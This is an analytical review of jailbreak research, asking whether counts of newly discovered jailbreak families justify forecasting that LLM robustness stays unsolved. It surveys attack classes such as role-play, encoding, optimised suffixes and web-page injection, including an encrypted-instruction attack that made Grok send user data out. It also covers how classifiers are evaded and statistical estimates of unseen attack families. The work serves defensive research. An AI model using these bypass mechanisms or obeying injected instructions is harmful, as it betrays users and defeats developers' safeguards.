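# How the rate of new jailbreak families should inform estimates of adversarial robustness

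## What counts as a new jailbreak family, and which forecast is at issue

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working as its developer intends when someone designs inputs to make it fail. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the best-known failure is the jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that makes a model give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Users and researchers have been finding jailbreaks in public chatbots since 2022. Developers fix the ones they learn about, but others turn up, so many people conclude that robustness will stay unsolved. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a new attack and what "unsolved" means.

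Sources define jailbreaks differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, describes a jailbreak as a prompt that bypasses safeguards and draws out something the system would normally refuse. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, also covers changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Attacks on the weights are a separate problem, because a patch can't reach a copy that the attacker already holds. In prompt injection, a related attack, text from an untrusted source overrides the instructions of an application or its user. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey, treats jailbreaks and injections as overlapping, with jailbreaks attacking the model's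 safety training and injections attacking the authority of someone's instructions.

### The layers around a deployed model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can protect it with several safeguards. One is built into the model. After the model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this step safety post-training in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The weakness of this training is incomplete coverage, so a model may refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in a form that rarely came up in training.

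The system around the model includes classifiers, smaller AI models that score text for harmful content. An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, builds them. Anthropic writes rules that list permitted and forbidden content. A language model without refusal training generates example prompts and answers for the rules, and Anthropic makes more by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. It then trains the classifiers on the resulting examples. After each token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

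Other safeguards work more slowly. Developers can monitor for patterns of misuse across many conversations, often after the fact, which may miss the first harmful answer but still catch the campaign. They can also reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted customers, and restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger monitoring. Bans make trial and error riskier, because each failed attempt brings the attacker closer to losing the account.

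An attack has to get past every layer of a defence. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, one attack in a thousand would get through. Real layers miss some of the same attacks, so one in a thousand is a best case. For example, a disguise that refusal training never covered may be just as unfamiliar to the input classifier. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face, target these shared gaps.

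### What a patch changes

"Patching" a jailbreak means different things for different defenses. In refusal training, the developer adds the attack and rewordings of it to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer, and retrains the model. For a classifier, the quickest change is to lower the threshold, which blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests. Amending the classifier's written rules, generating new examples and retraining it takes longer.

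Some attacks can be stopped only by redesigning the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such redesign at Anthropic. Attackers had found two ways past the separate input and output classifiers. They could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The output classifier was not given the prompt, so it lacked the context to detect these attacks. The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer and the prompt together.

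A monitoring patch adds a check for the jailbreak, which staff can also run over stored traffic to learn who used it earlier. An account ban removes a user but does not fix the jailbreak.

Patches also have side effects. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a classifier it had retrained to stop one reported technique also flagged more innocent coding requests. A draft severity scale from the company allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to fix.

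This matters for anyone who counts patches, because we learn very little about robustness from a new attack that appears the week after a developer blocked one phrase, and a good deal more from one that appears after a redesign.

### Ten attacks, or three, or one

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a useful distinction between primitives and variants. A primitive is a basic technique, such as role-play or encoding, that an attacker can combine with others. A variant is one concrete attack with every detail filled in. The paper's collection has 67 primitives, 21 of which are optional additions that an attacker can switch on or off. Those 21 alone allow 2<sup>21</sup> combinations, about two million, and the whole collection yields more than 100 million valid variants without anyone inventing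 a new technique.

A jailbreak family is a set of attacks that work through the same mechanism. This definition is imprecise because people describe mechanisms at different levels of detail.

Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot to discuss its detective novels without ever naming the murderer. In one week, ten readers get it to name one. Four ask in languages rarely used with the chatbot, three write the question in a simple code, and three break the question into innocent-looking fragments and have the chatbot put them together. No two readers typed the same thing, so the log lists ten new attacks. An engineer sorts them by technique and finds three: translation, encoding and fragmentation. Her manager notices that all ten hide a question the chatbot would have refused in its plain form, and reports one new problem, disguise. If the publisher had seen disguised questions before, the manager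 could have reported no new problems.

Published classifications disagree in this way. Damianakis and Psounis treat language switching, encoding and fragmentation as three techniques within one class, obfuscation. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, group translation with encoding but keep splitting separate, so the ten readers would score two under their scheme. The totals also differ. The MLCommons scheme has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, while *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families. Damianakis and Psounis, who classify prompt injections, have six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Maple and colleagues put each attack in one category, by its dominant mechanism, whereas Hong and colleagues give it every label that fits, so a single attack can raise several counts.

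Real collections can be as lopsided as the publisher's log. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. They can be counted as 28 separate attacks, or as one large cipher family and at most nine smaller ones.

Damianakis and Psounis offer an explicit test for novelty. An attack starts a new class only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, cannot be restated as a technique of an existing class, recurs in at least three independent sources or incidents, and calls for a different kind of defence. By this test, the most common candidates for a "new" class, such as gradual escalation over many turns, all belong to existing ones. But their six classes are meant to cover every part of a text that an attacker can alter, so nearly any attack will fit one of them. The discovery rate for new classes can therefore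 be near zero even if many attacks within the existing classes get past existing defences.

The classification also has to be stable. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) requires categories to keep their meaning over time, with new mechanisms added as new branches and old attacks left where they were. Otherwise, reclassifying attacks looks like a trend. If a researcher splits "encoding" into ciphers and translation in 2026, a chart of families gains one that year even though attackers have invented nothing new.

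For forecasting, it is probably most useful to group attacks that a single repair can stop, since counting them separately exaggerates the attackers' progress. This is only a rule of thumb, because the grouping then depends on the defence. For example, the exchange classifier helps against both of the attack types that prompted it, although they work quite differently.

How much a jailbreak unlocks is separate from how new it is. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the publisher's case, a universal jailbreak would reveal the murderer in most of the catalogue, while a narrow one would spoil a single book. Sharma and colleagues single out universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make something like a chemical weapon needs reliable answers to many questions and cannot check them. The cut-off for "most" is again a choice,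 and Timm and colleagues set it at success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

### The inference

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. After each patch so far, attackers have found a new class of attack.
2. Therefore they will find a new class after the next patch.
3. Therefore robustness will stay unsolved.

Versions of the premise are common among people who build defences. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. But step 1 can be true of variants without being true of families, and it gives a blocked phrase the same weight as a redesign. Step 2 assumes that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter, including the strength of the defences and the number of people searching. It also does not account for effort, so an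 attack that took ten minutes to find supports it as much as one that took a thousand hours.

Step 3 has a different problem. "Unsolved" can stand for at least four forecasts, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What it forecasts | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every deployed model will have some successful attack | Working attacks on every model that people test seriously, or a theoretical reason why defences must leave gaps | A proof for some deployed model that covers every possible input |
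| Arrival | People will go on finding new families at a stated rate | Dated discoveries under one fixed classification, with a record of the search effort | Few or no new families despite sustained search |
| Cost | Finding a universal jailbreak will take more, or less, than a stated effort | Timed attempts by skilled and motivated attackers | Successes that come in well below, or well above, the stated effort |
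| Containment | Harm done before detection and repair will stay below a stated limit | Measured detection and repair times, and records of what attackers did in the meantime | Long undetected use, or a serious jailbreak that nobody can repair |

The patch history in step 1 is evidence about existence and arrival. It includes no hours, dollars or repair times, so we can't infer anything about cost or containment from it.

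### How the claims come apart

Suppose a model certainly has a universal jailbreak, and a skilled person needs 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to find it. Suppose also that after every repair, another year of work turns up a jailbreak from a new family. Then the existence claim is true, and so is the arrival claim, at one new family a year for each full-time searcher. The three-step argument appears fully confirmed, even though anyone who can search for only a weekend or a month will find no jailbreak.

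Developers tend to defend their safeguards by pointing to the effort a jailbreak takes. Mrinank Sharma, speaking as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, granted that no system is perfect and said the question is "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?", as quoted by Communications of the ACM. Anthropic also writes that full robustness is probably impossible for any model, but that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very difficult. These two claims are consistent, though the second is the company's judgement of its own product and needs outside testing.

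The discovery rate could also fall to zero while jailbreaking still took almost no effort. If developers never managed to block one of the old families, attackers would have little reason to look for a new one.

For the same reason, the number of new families discovered per year is weak evidence even for the arrival claim. A hundred searchers who find two new families a year produce the same yearly rate as ten thousand who find two, though the yield per searcher is a hundred times lower in the larger group. Cunningham and colleagues use a better denominator, dividing the number of serious vulnerabilities by the number of queries from red-teamers, the people a developer enlists to attack its system. But they count individual attacks, which would have to be sorted into families before the rate could be used to measure how often new families appear.

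A single success shows that somebody could afford a jailbreak, but a failed search gives only a lower bound on its cost. Timm and colleagues therefore report a minimum cost for the models they could not break. That minimum applies only to attackers who use their method, which excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

If someone spends 2,000 hours finding a jailbreak and publishes it, the next attacker can use it without repeating that work, which is why Anthropic's draft severity scale includes how easily others can obtain a technique. The harm then depends on the length of the exposure window (the time from an attacker's first use of a jailbreak to its repair), how many people have the technique, and what the model can do for them. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, can therefore succeed even if the existence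 claim is true, provided that it can support specific limits on attacker effort and containment.

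## The public record of jailbreaks since 2022

The claim that a new class of attack follows every patch draws on a record that begins in 2022. That year, bloggers introduced the term "prompt injection" and Reddit users popularised a role-play jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", according to *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023). Also in 2022, Perez and Ribeiro got OpenAI's GPT-3 to abandon its instructions or reveal them. Sharing jailbreaks soon became a hobby. *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after the Reddit jailbreak, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts and found 803 accounts creating or sharing them.

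Most of the other well-known classes followed in 2023. *From static to adaptive* (2025) recounts attacks from that year that encode or translate a request, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) lists two that put worked examples in the prompt. Zou and colleagues automated the search for attacks with a program that searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes a forbidden answer more likely when added to the end of a request.

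Wei and colleagues explained why so many of these attacks worked, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) summarises their two causes as competing objectives and failures of generalisation. The objectives compete because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between them. The second cause is the incomplete coverage of refusal training described earlier.

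New AI products gave attackers new targets. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in which a researcher hid encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it sent the user's private data to the attacker.

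The table below lists the main classes. The date for multi-turn escalation comes from *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 published attacks. A dash means the works cited for that class document no specific fix.

| Class | How it works | Public by | What providers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Text tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions | 2022 | – |
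| Role-play | The user asks the model to answer as a character without rules | 2022 | OpenAI added countermeasures, but rewording could get round them (*Do Anything Now*) |
| Competing objectives | The request sets training to be helpful against training to refuse | 2023 | – |
| Optimised suffixes | A program searches for text that makes a forbidden answer likelier | 2023 | – |
| Encoding, translation and fragmentation | The request arrives in a form that refusal training rarely covered | 2023 | Anthropic trained classifiers on translated and disguised examples (2025), then redesigned them (2026) |
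| In-context examples, later "many-shot" | The prompt contains examples of a chatbot complying | 2023 | – |
| Multi-turn escalation | A conversation moves towards the forbidden request in small steps | 2023 | – |
| Attacks on agents | Instructions reach the model through a web page, document or tool | 2023 | Grok's provider learned of the encrypted attack in June 2026, and it still worked in August (SC Media) |
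| Attacks on reasoning models | The attack exploits the model's written reasoning | 2025 | – |

### How quickly a fixed detector goes out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trouble each new attack caused for one kind of existing defence. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The team generated the other 3,000 as simulated traffic from only 76 distinct prompts on JailbreakChat, a site where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, they drew ten of these prompts at random, favouring those with the most or fastest-rising votes, and attached a harmful request to each.

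The team then used the first month of data to train a detector, a small language model that sorts prompts into jailbreaks and harmless requests. Left unchanged, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine months.

Retraining recovered almost all of the loss. Each week the detector labelled that week's prompts, and the team retrained it on those labels for use the following week. Nobody checked the labels after the first month. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand harmless requests, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-retrained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained each week on human labels did no better.

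Self-labelling works when jailbreaks change slowly, because each week's detector still recognises nearly all of the next week's jailbreaks and so produces nearly correct labels for retraining. It also needs an accurate initial detector. With only one week of human labels and monthly retraining, at a slightly looser threshold, the self-labelled detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained.

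The retrained detector also did poorly on attacks unlike those in its training data. Piet and colleagues had left out automated attacks, which they considered costly and less common in practice. When they tested two, including the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, the detector caught only 14% and 10% of the prompts that drew a harmful answer. A second system caught more of the same prompts, 79% and 51%, because it tests what a prompt does and ignores its wording. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches ten other harmful requests to the jailbreak in turn, and checks how many kinds of harm a model then produces.

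The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% comes mostly from variants. All 76 prompts were written by people, fit in a single message and can carry any request, and part of the drift is a change in which prompts were popular. The rise can be explained without a new mechanism. The automated attacks did use an unfamiliar mechanism, and against them the same detector's catch rate fell from more than 99% of jailbreaks to one in seven or fewer. Both results probably overstate its performance, because the study assumed attackers did not know about the detector.

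Ordinary users seem to have changed their methods even less. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyzed more than two million chatbot conversations, scoring users' messages for length, vocabulary, predictability and other signs of complexity. Jailbreak attempts were about as complex as normal conversation and did not grow more complex over time. Harmful replies fell in June 2023, which the paper attributes to an update of the underlying model. It concludes that the popular picture of an escalating arms race is wrong, at least for everyday users.

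Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the chatbot's text as toxic. This definition includes plain rudeness and probably excludes requests hidden in a cipher. Their evidence on trends also comes from a single dataset. The study is a useful check on claims about amateurs but provides little evidence about experts, and Creo and colleagues leave open whether researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks that others then copy.

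### Rebuilding new attacks from old parts

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) asked whether new attacks contain new ideas. They gathered 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. For each jailbreak, their pipeline compared the original harmful request with the disguised version and listed the "skills" that the disguise used, such as giving the request an academic pretext. A language model named and described each skill. The 32 papers yielded 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates.

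The team then split the attacks at 15 August 2024. They compressed the skills from earlier attacks into a "Jailbreak Dictionary" of about 397 primitives. (They give the compression as roughly 35-fold. Dividing the two totals gives 43, presumably because the total of 16,901 includes skills from the later attacks.) Next they tried to rebuild each skill from the later attacks out of the dictionary. In outline, the method turns every description into a list of numbers and looks for weights such that

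new skill ≈ w<sub>1</sub> × primitive<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × primitive<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>397</sub> × primitive<sub>397</sub>

with nearly all of the weights at zero. On average, five to seven primitives were enough. The researchers also scored how well the chosen primitives explain each new skill. The score rose as the dictionary took in more attacks and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, on what appears to be a five-point scale. They read the plateau as a sign of diminishing novelty.

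If new attacks recombine old skills, training a model on combinations of those skills should help it resist attacks it has never seen. ASCoT, a training method based on this idea, rewrites harmful requests using several skills at once and trains the model to resist the results. Two small open models trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, gave less harmful answers to unseen attacks without refusing many more innocent requests. One of them did better than o4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on most attack families. Covering a wider range of skills in training helped, and resisting complicated attacks required training on requests that combined more of them.

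I think the training result is the stronger half of the evidence, because it does not depend on anyone judging that two descriptions match. If the later attacks had relied on wholly new mechanisms, training on old skills should not have helped much. But the people who designed those attacks had never heard of ASCoT, and someone designing an adaptive attack would look for whatever the training left out.

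### Could the dictionary miss a new mechanism?

A new skill could get a high score even though no existing defence stops it, most obviously because of how it is described. A language model will describe an unfamiliar trick in familiar words. Suppose a reader of detective novels discovers that the publisher's chatbot names the murderer whenever every second word of a question is in capitals. The model might describe this as "unusual formatting that distracts from the request". If the dictionary already contains "unusual formatting" and "distraction", the new skill gets a high score.

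The dictionary also allows about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives out of 397, so a good match is informative only if some skills would match badly. A fair test would move the cut-off to early July 2023, just before Zou and colleagues published their suffix search, and check whether the score drops for optimised suffixes. If it stayed high, the method could not detect even a clear case of novelty. The early rise in the score is mildly reassuring because it means that small dictionaries explained later attacks less well, although almost any dictionary explains more as it grows.

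The test period also covers only about three months, from mid-August to November 2024, before many of the attacks on agents and reasoning models appeared.

One way to avoid the problem of descriptions is to look inside the model. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), some of whom were also on the Déjà Vu team, fed 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers to the open model Mistral-7B and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. When they plotted the results in two dimensions, prompts from different families overlapped heavily. They conclude that attacks that look different as text can produce much the same activity inside the model.

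I find the plot less convincing than it first appears. Two dimensions can hide differences that show up in twenty, and even the 25 dimensions the team used later capture only 73% of the variation. The recordings also come from the moment the model is about to comply or refuse, so successful jailbreaks of any kind may look alike there. Kang and colleagues also ran a practical test, which gave modest support. A model trained on 100 examples chosen to cover the range of internal activity refused 498 of about 2,000 attacks, compared with 461 when the examples were chosen at random.

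*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* presents evidence that attacks all work by suppressing a "refusal feature" in the model's internal activity. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 attacks on 20 open models and found that attacks transferred more readily between models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways.

If every jailbreak suppresses the same feature, they all belong to one family, and nobody will ever discover a second. That would not reassure a developer much, because attackers could keep finding new ways to suppress the feature. A shared mechanism matters for forecasting if one repair can protect the feature, and it is still unclear whether different attacks depend equally on suppressing it.

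### Why counts of new attacks mislead

The largest audit of the research literature shows that novel attacks are hard to count. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. After merging duplicates, they had 2,521 distinct attacks. The suffix search by Zou and colleagues appeared under 29 names. When they cross-checked claims of novelty, they found 76 conflicts or suspicious cases and corrected 33 of them. They treat the 1,133 attacks still labelled novel as an upper bound, because their check would miss a false claim that no other paper contradicts.

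Iyer and colleagues report that the apparent rate of novelty peaked at 26.9% in the second half of 2023 and then settled at about 18%. The share of attacks counted as new depends on the denominator. In their breakdown by category, they divide novel attacks by all mentions, including every time a paper tests a famous old attack, which gives 628 out of 2,869, or 22%, for jailbreaks. Dividing by the 1,350 distinct jailbreaks instead gives 47%. If they calculated the half-yearly figures in the same way, some of the decline may be due to later papers including more old attacks for comparison.

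These figures are also not adjusted for search effort. The literature has grown, so the number of novel attacks would rise each year even if their share stayed constant, and nobody has recorded the hours spent finding them.

Academic incentives also push the count up. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that researchers have turned jailbreaks into a competition for slightly higher success rates. He argues that we learn nothing from another fictional scenario or encoding, or from a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, since everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Some colleagues have replied that incremental papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge, and others that deployed systems are getting more robust. Rando agrees that systems are getting more robust but credits most of the progress to closed systems with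 many components, which also make independent testing harder.

The targets keep changing too. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, attacks aimed at getting past a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74% of the distinct attacks in the audit by Iyer and colleagues, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. A chatbot that cannot open web pages is immune to instructions hidden on one, so some new families exist only because companies released products with new abilities. Counting these families biases estimates for an existing product by making its defence look worse than it is, but they are a good reason to expect trouble with the next product.

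Much of the communication between researchers and developers about jailbreaks stays private. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes obstacles to disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only if they sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

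Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and both authors are campaigning for reform, so they have an interest in the matter, but their testimony is first-hand. The secrecy distorts the record in two directions by hiding both successful attacks and repairs. An attack that made headlines may have stopped working the following week without anyone announcing it.

Disclosure has improved a little. Anthropic now runs a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity scale in November 2026, modelled on the one for software flaws. A shared scale would make jailbreaks easier to compare across companies.

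### Attackers who wait

The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that criminals and governments may be saving their strongest techniques for more capable models. If that is right, the public record makes today's safeguards look better than they are.

The post makes the argument with a small model. An attacker has a working jailbreak and can use it today or wait Δ months. The chance that it still works halves every h months, since the developer may improve its defences or somebody else may report the technique. But the AI model becomes more useful to the attacker over time. Each time its capability doubles, which takes τ months, the jailbreak gains as much value as it has today. The expected value of waiting is therefore

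U(Δ) = 2<sup>−Δ/h</sup> × (1 + Δ/τ)

and the best time to wait is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that number is negative.

The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. With a half-life h of one year, the attacker should wait 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected payoff. With a half-life of three months, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. The result depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks. The post mentions a median survival of about five years for undisclosed software flaws. At that half-life, the attacker should wait almost seven years.

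That answer is hard to believe, and it suggests that the model should account for the attacker's impatience. If the attacker values a payoff next month 5% less than the same payoff today, and the half-life is a year, the best wait drops from 13 months to five. If the discount is 20% a month, the attacker should strike immediately. A criminal who needs money is probably closer to the 20% rate than an intelligence agency is.

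I see two further problems with the argument. It treats a jailbreak's survival and the model's capability as separate, but they tend to change together. Developers often release new safeguards with a stronger model, so a saved jailbreak is most likely to fail just when the attacker planned to use it. The argument also assumes that using a jailbreak reveals it, but an attacker who can use one undetected doesn't have to choose between using it now and saving it for later.

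The post acknowledges that attackers may not be this strategic, and that they have little reason to hoard jailbreaks when developers leave even well-known ones unfixed, as some do. It calls a stockpile "reasonably likely" but offers no direct evidence of one. I would take the argument seriously for well-funded groups. It is a reason to leave room for unseen attacks in an estimate, but it gives no basis for deciding how much.

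### Recombination, and a thinner case for new mechanisms

The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts 34 published attacks into seven types, which allows a rough check on how often new types appear. The nine attacks from 2023 cover six of the types. The 25 from 2024 and 2025 add only one more, which makes small rearrangements to the text of a prompt. Some of the survey's dates are late. For example, it lists "Do Anything Now" under 2024, two years after it spread on Reddit. Correcting these dates would only move more attacks into the early years.

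Hindsight explains part of this pattern. People design a classification to fit the attacks they already know, then place new attacks in its broad categories. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, 60 categories each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest contains 126. Any of these categories could include a technique that relies on a new mechanism.

Recent attacks also seem to recombine known techniques. The attack on Grok combines encoding a request with hiding instructions on a web page, both of which were public ideas by 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them, in earlier research, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. AI now also helps refine attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), attack algorithms designed by an AI system outperformed existing ones.

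Fewer jailbreaks are good candidates for new mechanisms. Optimised suffixes are the clearest, given how completely they defeated a detector trained on human-written jailbreaks. Attacks on agents and on written reasoning may also qualify, because older chatbots had neither tools nor visible reasoning to exploit. But those two arrived with new kinds of product, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers find a new mechanism after a developer patches an existing one, and the three-step argument depends on that rate.

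The public record gives good reason to expect that known techniques will keep coming back in new combinations, and weaker reason to expect a steady supply of new mechanisms. A handful of undisclosed attacks could change the estimate for new mechanisms, whereas one more combination of old techniques would hardly affect the estimate for recombinations.

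## What counts of past discoveries say about attacks not yet found

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day on record. People reason in the same way when they argue that robustness will stay unsolved because every patch so far has failed, and we can use Laplace's formula to estimate how strongly past failures support that conclusion. Later formulas from wartime codebreaking and ecology address the harder question of how many kinds of attack have not yet been found.

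### A streak of broken patches

Suppose a developer has patched a model twelve times and attackers have got past all twelve patches. Let q be the chance that attackers break any given patch. Nobody knows q, so Laplace's approach treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given q, the chance of k breaks in a row is q<sup>k</sup>, so a streak of breaks makes high values of q more plausible in proportion to q<sup>k</sup>. Averaging over all values gives the rule of succession:

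P(next patch falls) = ∫q<sup>k+1</sup>dq ÷ ∫q<sup>k</sup>dq = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

P(next m patches all fall) = (k + 1)/(k + m + 1)

With k = 12, the next patch falls with probability 13/14, or 93%. The probability that the next twelve all fall is 13/25, or 52%, and for the next hundred it is 12%. This probability approaches zero as the number of future patches grows, so the calculation does not support the claim that every future patch will fall.

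That result is built into the starting point. An even spread over all values of q puts zero probability on q being exactly 1, and no streak can raise a probability from zero. Someone who suspects that language models are breakable in principle should begin with some probability p on "always breakable". If that hypothesis is true, the streak was certain to happen. Under the even spread, its probability was only 1/(k + 1). Bayes' theorem then gives

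P(always breakable, after k breaks) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/(k + 1))

A person who started at 10% should now be at 59%. The table shows other starting points, all after twelve breaks.

| Starting belief in "always breakable" | Next patch falls | Next twelve all fall | Every future patch falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 52% | 0% |
| 1% | 94% | 58% | 12% |
| 10% | 97% | 80% | 59% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

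The probability initially given to "always breakable" barely affects the forecast for the next patch and largely determines the forecast for all future patches. Twelve breaks in a row multiply the odds of "always breakable" by 13, which is substantial evidence. But the initial probability has to come from something other than the streak, such as a theoretical reason why defences must leave gaps.

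The calculation also gives all twelve patches equal weight and assumes that the log is complete, but patches that hold tend not to be reported. If the developer had issued fifteen patches and three had held, the estimated chance that the next one gets broken would drop to (12 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 76%, and "always breakable" would be false. In practice, nobody can count those three as permanent successes, because someone may break them next year. A log can only record patches as broken or not yet broken, so it can never refute the claim that every patch eventually gets broken.

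### Families that nobody has seen

A better record would include the family of each successful attack. Suppose testers log 200 successful attacks on one model and sort them into 40 families, of which six appear once, four appear twice and the rest appear more often.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out what to do with such counts while breaking German ciphers. Take one of the 200 successes away at random and ask whether its family appears among the other 199. It fails to appear only if it was one of the six families seen once. That happens in 6 cases out of 200, so

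P(next success belongs to a new family) ≈ f<sub>1</sub>/n = 6/200 = 3%

where f<sub>1</sub> is the number of families seen exactly once. In symbols, if family i makes up a share p<sub>i</sub> of all successes, the expected value of f<sub>1</sub> is the sum of n·p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup> over all families. Dividing by n gives the chance that a success belongs to a family missing from n − 1 others.

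The number of unseen families needs a different estimate, due to the statistician Anne Chao. Write λ for the number of times we would expect to see a family in the sample. For rare families, the chance of seeing it zero times is about e<sup>−λ</sup>, once λe<sup>−λ</sup>, and twice λ²e<sup>−λ</sup>/2. Adding these up over all families gives the expected values of f<sub>0</sub>, f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then says that

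(Σλe<sup>−λ</sup>)² ≤ (Σe<sup>−λ</sup>) × (Σλ²e<sup>−λ</sup>), so f<sub>0</sub> ≥ f<sub>1</sub>²/(2f<sub>2</sub>)

In the example, the formula gives 36/8, so at least 4.5 families remain unseen. This bound is exact only if all families are equally common, which jailbreak families are not, so the true number is probably higher. A thousand extremely rare families would hardly change f<sub>1</sub> or f<sub>2</sub>, and the formula would miss nearly all of them.

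The 3% is also shakier than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate for a different purpose, gives a guarantee due to McAllester and Ortiz. With probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 200 successes and 95% confidence, the error bound is 36 percentage points. The testers can guarantee only that the chance of a new family is below 39%, and narrowing the bound to one point would take about 257,000 successes. This bound covers the worst case. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies these methods to software testing, cites a result that the average squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of successes. Here that means a typical error of up to seven points, which is still more than twice the estimate.

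The formula errs towards caution only on average, though some users treat it as a safe upper limit. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends it to software developers as a cautious estimate. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, against a true figure of 27.7%, but it was below the true figure in 47% of the runs.

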